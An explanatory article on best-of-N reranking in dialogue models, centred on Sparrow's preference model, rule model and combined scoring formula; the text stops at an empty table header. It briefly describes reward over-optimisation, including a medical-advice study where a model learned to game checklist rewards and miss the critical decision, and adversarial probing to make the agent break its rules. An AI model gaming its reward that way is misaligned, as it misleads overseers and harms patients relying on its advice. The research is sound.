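# Best-of-N reranking of dialogue replies with a preference model and a rule model

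## Sampling, scoring and selecting replies: the ideas needed

Best-of-N reranking is a way to get better replies from a language model without changing the model. For each user message, the system generates N candidate replies, scores them with separate models, and shows only the one with the highest score. The defining example in dialogue is Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sparrow ranked eight candidates by how much people would probably like them and how well they followed a list of written rules. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) still describes the method as widely used.

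### Where different replies come from

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) explains that at each step, a neural network turns the conversation so far into raw scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

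Two settings control how random the draw is. The first, temperature, divides the logits before the softmax. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives an example with four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of about 0.64 at temperature 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 2. The second setting, nucleus sampling or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, it keeps three of the four tokens in the example and discards the fourth, which has a probability of about 2%. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls nucleus sampling the default in deployed conversational systems, usually after a temperature adjustment. Sparrow also generated its replies with nucleus sampling.

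Small differences early in a reply grow because every later token depends on the earlier ones. A reply that opens with "Yes" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "It depends". Two replies sampled for the same message can therefore differ in their facts, their tone, or whether they contain financial advice that the rules forbid. Best-of-N depends on this variation. Near temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, so the candidates are almost identical and reranking has little effect. A high temperature increases the variation but also makes poor tokens more likely, so the average candidate gets worse.

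Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a conversation $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers call this distribution over replies the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The N candidates are independent draws from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$.

### Two kinds of score

A preference model estimates which replies people will like. Its training data are comparisons: people see two or more candidates for the same message and pick the best. The model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts it until differences between scores predict the choices people made. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula:

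$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. To compare more than two candidates, Sparrow's preference model, called the "Preference RM" (reward model), applies a softmax to all the scores. For a pair, this gives the same probabilities as above.

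The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the scores' absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Jacobson and colleagues note that raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts. A reply that scores 4 on one question may be worse than a reply that scores 2 on another. Plain best-of-N avoids this problem because it compares only candidates for the same turn. The problem arises when a designer wants to set a fixed quality threshold or combine the preference score with a number that has its own scale.

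Sparrow's rule model (the "Rule RM") takes a written rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and a dialogue, and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule anywhere in the dialogue. The labels come from adversarial probing, in which a participant receives one rule, tries to get the agent to break it, and then records whether the agent did. For ranking, Glaese and colleagues use the probability that the agent *followed* the rule, so that higher is better for both rule and preference scores. In principle, a rule score of 0.9 means the same thing on every prompt, but training doesn't guarantee that nine in ten dialogues with that score are compliant.

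To rank candidates on both counts, the system builds one combined score $s(x, y)$ from the preference score and the rule scores. There are several recipes for this. Whatever the recipe, best-of-N selection is one line:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i = 1, \dots, N} s(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

Glaese and colleagues write "model@N" for a model that replies this way, so "model@8" draws eight candidates per turn.

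### Selecting replies versus training the policy

Developers can also use the same scores to train the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy generates replies, the scoring models grade them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The objective usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because without it the policy tends to drift towards replies that the scoring models overrate.

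Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe using the scoring model as a reranker instead of a training objective, so the policy needs no extra training and the method works with almost any model. However, the system must generate and score N replies for every one it shows. Training on the scores takes a lot of compute once but adds none at inference time. Glaese and colleagues combined the two methods, and a developer can rerank replies from a policy already trained on the same scores.

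Selection leaves the weights fixed but changes the distribution of replies the user sees, so that high-scoring replies appear more often than in ordinary draws from $\pi$. One can then ask how much better the new distribution is and how far it is from the old one.

### What N buys when the scorer is perfect

Suppose for now that the scores rank candidates exactly by true quality. No real scorer does, so the figures below are ceilings.

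The simplest measure is how often the selected reply beats a single fresh draw from the same policy. The N candidates and the fresh reply all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best of the N + 1. The fresh reply is therefore best with probability 1/(N + 1), and the selected reply wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 67% for two candidates and 89% for eight. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper bound, because ties lower the actual win rate. Their example is a model with two equally likely replies, one better than the other. However large N is, the fresh draw is the better reply half the time, and the selected reply can then at best tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

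A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Measuring how much better the selected reply is requires knowing how widely quality varies. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best candidate is a standard quantity. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it in standard deviations above the mean. The last column of the table is the formula, derived below, for the distance between the new distribution and the old.

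| N | Win rate N/(N + 1) | Expected best score (standard deviations) | Added by the last doubling | log N − (N − 1)/N (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.42 | 0.39 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97% | 2.07 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 98% | 2.34 | 0.27 | 3.17 |

Each doubling of N adds less than the one before and takes twice as many extra replies. Going from one candidate to two takes one extra reply and raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 32 to 64 takes 32 extra replies and raises it by 0.27. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that, in best-of-N, the expected maximum of N standard normal scores cannot exceed $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. This bound grows very slowly once N is in the dozens.

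The table gives gains in standard deviations, so the gain in points depends on how much the scores of a prompt's candidates vary. Eight candidates yield a gain of 2.84 points if the standard deviation is 2 points, but almost nothing if the candidates are nearly all alike. *AdaBoN* (2025) starts from the observation that the distribution of scores differs from prompt to prompt, so using the same N for all prompts wastes computation on some of them.

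The best of N replies also wins less often with people than it does on score. Suppose a preference model is exactly right and its scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The best of eight replies outscores a fresh reply 89% of the time. But many of those leads are small, and under the Bradley-Terry formula people fairly often choose the lower-scoring of two close replies. Averaged over the possible leads, people would prefer the best of eight roughly three times in four. So a human win rate well under N/(N + 1) doesn't by itself show that the scorer is bad.

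### How far selection moves the policy

The standard measure of the distance between the selected replies and the policy's own is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. Writing $\pi^{(N)}$ for the distribution of selected replies, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(N)}} \left[ \log \frac{\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right]$$

in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when N = 1. Researchers watch it because a small divergence suggests that the model's other abilities have survived, and because it puts best-of-N and reinforcement learning on one axis.

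The usual formula for best-of-N takes three steps. First replace each candidate's score with its quantile $u$, the share of the policy's replies to that prompt that score lower. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, the density of $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$, piled up near 1. The divergence is then the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over winners, which equals $\log N$ plus $(N - 1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That average is $-1/N$, and the result is

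$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For years papers quoted this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, sometimes far above the true value. In their two-reply example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.20 at N = 8 and 3.17 at N = 64, and keeps growing with N. The derivation fails there because it assumes that scores are continuous and no two draws have the same score. When a model has only a few plausible replies, the best one soon appears in nearly every batch, so drawing more candidates has little further effect.

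Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the single likeliest reply. If no reply has more than one chance in a million, as should easily be the case for a paragraph of explanation, the error at N = 64 is under 0.01 nats. When Google's Gemma 9B model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around twenty candidates. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, also proved that the formula never undershoots, using a different route and weaker assumptions, and found that it is exact when there are infinitely many replies, each with its own score on a continuous scale. A published curve that plots quality against the formula can therefore make best-of-N look worse than it is, but not better.

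Mroueh also proves that if a prompt's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy at divergence $D$ from the original can raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. For normal scores, the formula's values of $D$ give ceilings of 1.55 standard deviations at N = 8 and 2.52 at N = 64. Best-of-N gains 1.42 and 2.34 in the table, more than nine-tenths of the ceiling in both cases. Reinforcement learning on the same scores can therefore do little better unless it moves further from the original policy, though it needs much less compute per reply once training is over.

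### Rules, and prompts on which every candidate fails

Compliance with rules works differently from quality, because one compliant candidate can be enough. Let $v$ be the probability that a single candidate breaks a rule on one particular prompt. The draws are independent once the prompt is fixed, so all N candidates break a rule with probability $v^N$, and at least one is compliant with probability

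$$1 - v^N$$

When $v$ is 0.5, the chance that eight candidates include at least one compliant reply is 99.6%. The chance falls to 57% when $v$ is 0.9 and to 8% when $v$ is 0.99. In that last case, even 64 candidates raise it only to 47%. If $v$ is 1, the chance is zero for every $N$.

In that last case, no scorer can help. Selection can make a reply at most N times as probable as it was under the policy, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero. If the policy never declines a certain kind of request, fixing that requires something other than selection, such as training on examples of good refusals or using a fixed fallback message.

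The formula should use the violation rate for the individual prompt. Using an average over many prompts underestimates how often all the candidates fail. If $v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a set of hostile prompts, its average is 0.5, and $0.5^8$ suggests that all eight candidates fail 0.4% of the time. The correct calculation averages $v^8$ over the prompts, which gives 1/9, or 11%. Nearly all of those failures come from the prompts with the highest $v$, where extra candidates help least.

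The same arithmetic applies to mathematics and coding problems, with "correct" in place of "compliant". *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the chance of solving problem $i$ in $k$ attempts as $1 - (1 - p_i)^k$ and then averages over problems of differing difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the failure rate shrinks exponentially on each problem, but the average over problems can follow a slower power law if enough of them are very hard. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that if the average failure rate falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, halving it requires $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many samples. For $\alpha = 1/2$, each halving requires four times as many.

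Even when a compliant candidate exists among the N, the system still has to pick it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a selector that chooses a correct answer 88% of the time when one is present. As N grows, the accuracy of the delivered answers levels off at 88%. For a rule model, the damaging error is the missed violation, where the model scores a rule-breaking candidate as compliant. If people would also like that candidate, the preference score will push it towards the top.

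Even with a perfect rule model, rejecting replies that break a rule leaves fewer candidates from which to select for quality. If half the candidates break a rule and quality is unrelated to compliance, a system that samples eight candidates has about four left, and the expected gain in quality falls from 1.42 standard deviations to about 1.

### Over-optimisation

The proxy score is the number used for ranking, and the gold score, which comes from people or a stronger model, stands for true quality. Because scorers make mistakes, the candidate with the highest proxy score may win partly because the scorer overrates it, and a larger N gives overrated candidates more chances to appear. Over-optimisation is selection so strong that the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows why ordinary accuracy tests can miss this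 problem: at N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, which is too small a region to affect an average much. What happens there depends on the scorer's errors. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, more candidates keep helping, but if large errors are common enough (heavy tails), the selected reply eventually does no better than a random one. On real pools of 32 candidates per prompt, Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare and confined to code generation. However, their tasks had checkable answers, which most dialogue lacks, and a quality curve still rising at 32 candidates may fall later. Since 2022 researchers have measured these curves directly, using a stronger model in place of human judges.

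## Sparrow: how eight candidate replies are generated and scored

DeepMind designed Sparrow to answer questions in conversation, searching the web when that helps. In an example from Glaese and colleagues, a user who has been asking about the International Space Station types "What do they do up there?" With N = 8, Sparrow writes eight replies to a message like this and keeps one.

### Four direct replies and four from search results

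The policy is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on dialogues that raters liked and that broke no rules, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. On every turn the policy uses two prompts, each opening with a sample conversation to imitate. The first prompt shows the agent answering straight away. Given this prompt and the dialogue so far, the policy writes four replies using nucleus sampling (temperature 1, p = 0.8). The second prompt shows the agent searching before it answers, and the policy uses it to write two search queries. The input again includes the dialogue, so a query can name the astronauts even though the user wrote only "they".

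Software then sends both queries to Google Search and takes up to two results for each. From each page it cuts a fragment of at most 500 characters around the snippet Google returned, since the prompt, dialogue and evidence must all fit into 2,048 tokens. The policy writes four more replies, each from a single fragment, so no reply can combine two sources.

After the preference model and the rule model have scored all eight candidates, the user sees the highest-scoring reply. If that reply was based on a search result, the interface shows the fragment of the result next to it as evidence.

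Selection therefore also decides whether the answer cites evidence. Glaese and colleagues also built a version that decides before generating replies, based on whether the model assigns a higher probability to a search query or a direct reply as the next line. Reranking decides after the replies are generated, so it can favor a reply without evidence when the search result is useless. In one of their printed examples, which asks whether guns work when wet, the search found nothing relevant and reranking selected a reply without evidence.

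The formulas for best-of-N assume that all candidates come from one distribution, but Sparrow mixes four direct replies with four search-based ones. If a question plainly needs evidence, the direct replies have little chance of being chosen, and if the user asks "How are you?", the search-based ones do. In such cases the choice is closer to best-of-four, where the expected gain for normally distributed scores is 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for best-of-eight. The search-based replies also come in pairs that share a query, so one bad query can spoil two of them. However, the direct and search-based replies probably differ from each other more than eight replies to a single prompt would, and reranking depends on that variation.

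### What the preference model learned from

The preference model is another fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla. It learned from about 73,000 comparisons, each with two to five replies to a question or an unfinished dialogue. The largest group, 32,405 comparisons, had four options. The standard format for these had two replies with evidence and two without, so a rater's choice reflected both the reply itself and whether evidence belonged there. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) explains that the model learned from these choices when an answer should have support. Another 23,412 comparisons came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answers single questions and backs each answer with a quotation from the web.

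The team split every comparison into pairs, each containing the winner and one loser, and added a random reply from another conversation to each pair as a distractor. The distractors help the model penalise off-topic answers, which would be rare if every option were a reply to the right message.

With $r_i$ for the score of option $i$ and $r_b$ for the score of the option that the rater chose, training minimises

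$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}\right] + \beta\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. The middle term fits the softmax over the scores to the raters' choices. The $\beta$ term pushes the scores in a comparison to add up to zero, which roughly pins down the absolute level that comparisons leave open. Raters could also mark every option as bad. The team then treated the comparison as if it included a phantom option with a score of 0, so that the real options would end up with negative scores.

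The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ belongs to a side task taken from GopherCite. For replies with evidence, the model also predicts whether raters found the reply both supported and plausible. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) told raters that a plausible answer is a reasonable reply to the question, and that evidence supports an answer if it is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. Glaese and colleagues found that the side task made the model better at predicting preferences.

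"Supported" here means that a short fragment of evidence would convince a reader, so a supported reply can still be false. When someone asked Sparrow what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, the reply selected from eight candidates said that firemen burn them down, and cited a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence.

The preference labels also have limits. When raters chose among three replies in the main evaluation, they agreed only 67% of the time, excluding ties, so even a perfect model of the average rater would often mispredict an individual one. Many of the people who supplied preference data had never done the rule tasks, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. If so, the preference model learned to score highly some replies that the rule model is meant to penalize.

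### One classifier for 23 rules

Sparrow has 23 rules. Some concern serious harm, such as threats, sexual aggression and attacks on someone's identity. Others forbid Sparrow from claiming to have a body, feelings or a life history, or from giving medical, legal or financial advice. Four concern helpfulness, including one against needless repetition.

A single rule model covers all of them. Its input is a template that contains the dialogue, the text of one rule, and the question whether Sparrow followed that rule. The team fine-tuned Chinchilla to continue the template with "Yes" or "No", whichever matched the human label. The probability of "Yes" then serves as the score for that rule, and swapping in the text of another rule gives the next score. (The scorers and the policy share most of their layers, which keeps the cost down.)

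The labels came from 14,576 adversarial dialogues, plus some free conversations. People rated each adversarial dialogue for one or more rules on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team dropped the "unsure" ratings, grouped the rest into "break" or "follow", and used 70% of the dialogues for training and 30% for testing.

The data cover the rules very unevenly. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions has 4,302 ratings, 41% of them violations, or about 1,760. The rule against sexual aggression has 284 ratings, 13% of them violations, or about 37, and the rule against threats has about 47 violations. The team collected less data on rules covering nastier content to spare the raters. The model may partly make up for this by applying what it learned from one rule to another, but it seems most likely to miss violations of the rules with so few examples.

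Glaese and colleagues tested whether it was worth writing 23 rules rather than training one classifier to tell "harmful" from "harmless". They used 538 dialogues in which participants had probed for specific harms. Two further raters checked every dialogue against all the harm rules, and a dialogue counted as a violation if either rater saw any rule broken. The team trained a rule classifier and a harmful-or-harmless classifier on 70% of this set, then compared them on the remaining dialogues, about 160, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen rule-breaking dialogue gets a higher violation score than a randomly chosen compliant one.

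| Training data | Rule-conditioned model | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-conditioned model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Human raters also agreed more on specific questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

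The 0.85 has two limitations. First, the models differed in more than the rules, which may explain some of the gap. The general classifier had a new output layer, while the rule model answered a question in words, which is closer to Chinchilla's original training. Second, and more important for reranking, the team judged whether a dialogue broke any rule by its highest violation probability across the rules, so one clear breach was enough to flag it. Sparrow's ranking formula averages the same scores, so the 0.85 doesn't directly measure how well the formula detects violations.

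### The combined score

Let $R_{pr}$ be a candidate's preference score, $\bar{R}_{pr}$ the average preference score on a validation set, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ the probability that the agent followed rule $i$ out of $n$. Glaese and colleagues rank candidates by

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\bar{R}_{pr}}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i} \right)^{1/n}$$

The left-hand factor equals $1/(1 + e^{-(R_{pr} - \bar{R}_{pr})})$, the sigmoid of the candidate's preference score minus the average score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the candidate to a reply with an average score. An average reply gets 0.5. The sigmoid puts preference on a scale from 0 to 1, like the rule scores, and it flattens near 1, so improving a reply from very good to excellent raises the factor only slightly.

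Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) later explained why multiplying makes sense in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. If each factor is the probability that a reply is good in one respect, and the judgements are independent, the product is the probability that it is good in *all* respects. They compare a reply that has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. The two replies tie when their raw Bradley-Terry scores are added, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, which favours the reply that does well on both properties.

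The right-hand factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores. Glaese and colleagues describe the formula as loosely inspired by the product of experts, a method for combining several probability models by multiplying them. In the original method, which Hinton (2000) describes in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, each expert can enforce one constraint, and data that violate it are ruled out however well they satisfy the others. With the exponent $1/n$, breaking one rule no longer rules out a reply by itself.

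### A candidate that breaks a rule and wins

The scores and arithmetic in this example are invented and do not come from the Sparrow paper. Suppose a user asks where to put some savings. Candidate A names a fund and tells the user to buy it, which breaks the rule against financial advice. Candidate B explains how funds differ. Candidate C stiffly refuses to answer. The paper gives the number of rules in the formula only as $n$, so the example assumes that all 23 are included.

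| Candidate | Preference score above average | Preference factor | Rule scores | Rule factor | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0.73 | one at 0.05, 22 at 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| B | +0.2 | 0.55 | all at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.38 | all at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

A wins even though the rule model assigns a 95% probability that it breaks a rule. The rule model detected the violation, but the other terms in the formula outweighed it. A would still win, by 0.61 to 0.54, if the formula included only 18 rules, the number the team used in its adversarial tests.

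The exponent is the cause. Dropping one rule score from 0.98 to 0.05 multiplies the product by about 0.05, but the 23rd root of that is 0.88, so A loses only 12% of its combined score. The loss depends on how many rules there are and on how sure the rule model is:

| Score of the broken rule (others at 0.98) | 1 rule | 5 rules | 23 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
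| 0.05 | 95% | 45% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 75% | 26% | 7% |

A rule-breaking reply can make up the 12% with a small lead in preference score. Against a compliant reply of average quality, it needs a lead of about 0.28, which means raters would choose it only 57% of the time. The sigmoid flattens at high scores, so the rule-breaking reply needs a larger lead against a better compliant reply. It needs 0.60 if the compliant reply scores 1 point above average, and no lead is enough once the compliant reply scores about 2 points above average, because the preference factor can't exceed 1. A breach like A's is therefore most dangerous when the compliant candidates are mediocre.

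Without the exponent, the scores would be 0.02 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.30 for C, and B would win. Glaese and colleagues do not explain why they included it, but two reasons are plausible. First, a reply that scores 0.98 on every rule gets a plain product of 0.63 with 23 rules and 0.13 with 100, so with more rules, tiny differences in rule scores would outweigh the preference score. Second, many of Sparrow's rules overlap. One hateful remark can break the rules on insults, identity attacks, stereotypes and harassment together, and a plain product would lower the reply's score four times for it.

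That overlap also means that dilution leaves some breaches with a smaller penalty than others. If the hateful remark scores 0.05 on all four rules, it loses 40% of its combined score even with the exponent. Financial advice may break just one rule, in which case it loses only 12%. The formula also has no weights for severity, so a threat that breaks one rule lowers the score as much as needless repetition does, if the rule model is equally sure of both.

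Most of the 23 rules are irrelevant to a question about savings. Any sensible reply scores close to 1 on the rules against making threats or claiming to have a body, and these scores reduce the effect of the one that matters. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, addressed the same problem with a pool of 100 safety rules. They trained a model to pick, for each pair of replies, the five rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the replies differ most. They used an ordinary average of the five scores to label training data, but the idea would also apply to reranking. If Sparrow's formula used five rules and A scored 0.05 on one of them, A's overall score would fall to 0.40 and it would lose to B.

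A geometric mean can penalize a single bad score heavily if that score is close to zero. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses a geometric mean of step scores to choose among eight candidate solutions to visual reasoning problems. A step with the worst possible score counts as a number close to zero, which sharply lowers the whole solution's score. This method did best or nearly best among the ways of combining scores that the paper compares. Sparrow's formula would be as strict if the rule model gave clear breaches scores of one in a billion, but Glaese and colleagues do not report how extreme its scores were in practice.

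### Two complications in real dialogues

The example measures preference from a fixed average, but preference scores have no common zero across prompts, and Wang and colleagues stress that a sigmoid is sensitive to where the zero is. If the preference model scored every reply to the savings question 2 points higher, the combined scores would become 0.82, 0.88 and 0.81, and B would win. A reply that breaks a rule may therefore win on one prompt and lose on another for reasons unrelated to the replies. During training, a penalty pulls the scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero, which should limit such shifts but can't remove them. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a separate reference for each prompt. For helpfulness, they sample 64 replies and use the 85th percentile of their scores.

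The other complication is that the rule model scores the whole dialogue, and its training labels don't show where a breach happened. If Sparrow already gave financial advice two turns ago, the score for that rule should be low for every candidate, including those that now behave well. This shared penalty does not by itself change the ranking, but the rule model can no longer separate a candidate that repeats the breach from one that doesn't. If the financial-advice score is 0.05 for all three candidates, A keeps its 0.63 while B drops from 0.54 to 0.47. Once a user has got Sparrow to break a rule, selection would therefore be less effective at preventing a second breach of the same rule, unless the model scores two breaches noticeably lower than one.

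### The additive reward used in training

For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues combined the same kinds of score in a different way. The reward for an agent reply is

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde{R}_{pr} + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - \left(\beta T + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}\right)$$

The tildes mean that the team subtracted a running average from each score and divided by a running standard deviation, so that preference and rule scores had similar ranges. $T$ is the number of tokens, $\beta$ sets a small penalty on length (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the preference model's loss), and $\gamma$ is a large penalty for a badly formatted reply. The preference part also uses a second preference model, trained only on replies without evidence. Reranking has no length penalty and uses only the preference model whose inputs included evidence.

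This sum puts no upper limit on preference, so a high enough preference score can always offset a rule violation. In the reranking formula, A cannot outscore a compliant reply whose preference score is 2 points above average, however strongly A is preferred. The sum also uses the rule scores directly, whereas the geometric mean in reranking in effect averages their logarithms. A fall in a rule score from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore barely changes the sum but more than doubles the loss in reranking.

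Whether the sum favours A or B depends on how widely the scores vary. If the preference scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the financial-advice scores have one of 0.1, A's breach puts it 9.3 standard deviations below B on that rule. Dividing by 23 gives a penalty of 0.40, half of A's 0.8 lead in preference. The training reward would then favour A as well, so reranking would accept a rule breach for a higher preference score, just as the policy had already been trained to do.

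*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises such sums because many slightly positive rewards can hide one critically low one, and because a sum rewards improving what is already good as much as repairing what is unacceptable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical advice, from experiments that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of checklist items. The model's score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to score on easy items and to obscure or miss the decision that mattered, such as sending the patient to hospital. Grouping the same items so that a group counted only if all its items were satisfied recovered about a third of the loss.

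Choosing among eight replies exploits a weakness in a reward much less than thousands of training updates do, so the damage in Sparrow's reranking was probably far smaller. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero when a reply fails an essential criterion, a remedy that would suit both training and reranking. If the financial-advice rule were marked as essential, A would score zero and B would win.

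## Sparrow: what selecting among eight replies improved

Glaese and colleagues measured which replies paid raters preferred and how often the raters could get Sparrow to break a rule. They tested three kinds of model: Chinchilla with only a prompt (the "prompted" model), Chinchilla after supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues, and the reinforcement-learned model. Reranking works with all three, so the results give some evidence of what selection and training each added.

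### Preference against two baselines

Each dialogue in the preference test began with one of 200 opening messages. Half were questions from ELI5, a dataset in which people ask for simple explanations, and half came from conversations in which participants were told to ask factual questions. On every turn the rater chose among three replies: one from the model under test, one from a prompted model that never searches, and one from a prompted model that searches on every turn. The team worried that with only two options, raters would get into the habit of always picking the reply with evidence, or always the one without, and stop reading carefully.

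A model no better than the two baselines would win about a third of the time. The N/(N + 1) formula doesn't apply here because the competing replies come from other models, not the same policy.

Reranking raised the preference rate for all three kinds of model. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart and gives no percentages in the text, so any exact figure quoted for them is an estimate from the chart. The reinforcement-learned model's gain is measured from @2 to @8, unlike the others, because its baseline already picks between two candidates, one with evidence and one without.

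The raters often disagreed about which of the three replies was best, so even a model that always gave the best reply would lose some comparisons. This limits how large the measured gains can be.

This test is also close to what the preference model learned to predict, because its training data came from similar comparisons. A higher preference rate shows that selection finds replies people like, but not that those replies are more accurate or follow the rules.

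### Adversarial probing and the 8% figure

In the other test, raters received one of 18 rules and tried to get the system to break it. The final system, RL@8, broke the rule in 8% of these attempts. DeepMind says its original dialogue model did so roughly three times as often, which would be about 24%. A news summary, *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, gives 20% for the original model. That number is not in the paper's text, so it was probably estimated from a chart.

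Sparrow's drop to an 8% violation rate reflects the whole system, because RL@8 differs from the prompted model in both training and reranking. Glaese and colleagues credit the lower violation rates to training, because both the supervised and the reinforcement-learned models broke fewer rules than the prompted ones. They credit the higher preference rate to reranking. They base their statement that reinforcement learning and reranking are complementary on these results.

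The Sparrow paper also plots preference against rule violations, because either is easy to improve alone. An agent that always says it can't answer, for example, breaks no rules but is useless. RL@8 came out best on both measures, ahead of RL@2, so for the reinforcement-learned policy the extra candidates increased preference without increasing violations.

Training and selection are likely to help each other, because selection can only pick from what the policy writes, and training changes what it is likely to write. If training cuts the violation rate on a hostile message from 90% to 50%, the chance that at least one of eight candidates is compliant rises from 57% to 99.6%.

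How much the rule scores contribute to reranking is unknown. For training, the team did run the relevant experiment, with evidence and reranking switched off:

- Rewarding the policy for preference alone made raters like its replies much more, but it also broke rules more often.
- Adding hostile conversations to the training data, some from people and some from a language model prompted to write adversarial questions, reduced the violations.
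- Adding the rule reward reduced them as well, and the two together gave the lowest violation rate. Raters still clearly preferred the resulting model to the prompted one.

The team did not report the matching experiment for selection, which would compare ranking by preference alone with ranking by the full combined score. It would have been useful because training on preference alone pushed the policy towards breaking rules, and choosing the most likeable of eight replies could do the same on a smaller scale. The rule factor is meant to prevent this, but with 23 rules in the formula, one clear breach may lower a reply's score by only about 12%.

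### Supported and plausible answers

The most detailed reranking results are about evidence. During the preference test, raters also marked which turns needed a factual answer. When the model gave evidence on one of these turns, the raters judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

The paper labels its error margins as 90% intervals, but they match one standard error, so they are too narrow by a factor of about 1.64. The intervals below are recalculated from the published rates and sample sizes. The last column is the rate multiplied by the share of turns on which the model gave evidence.

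| Model | Supported and plausible, when evidence given (90% interval) | Turns rated | Evidence given when needed | Supported and plausible, of all turns needing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
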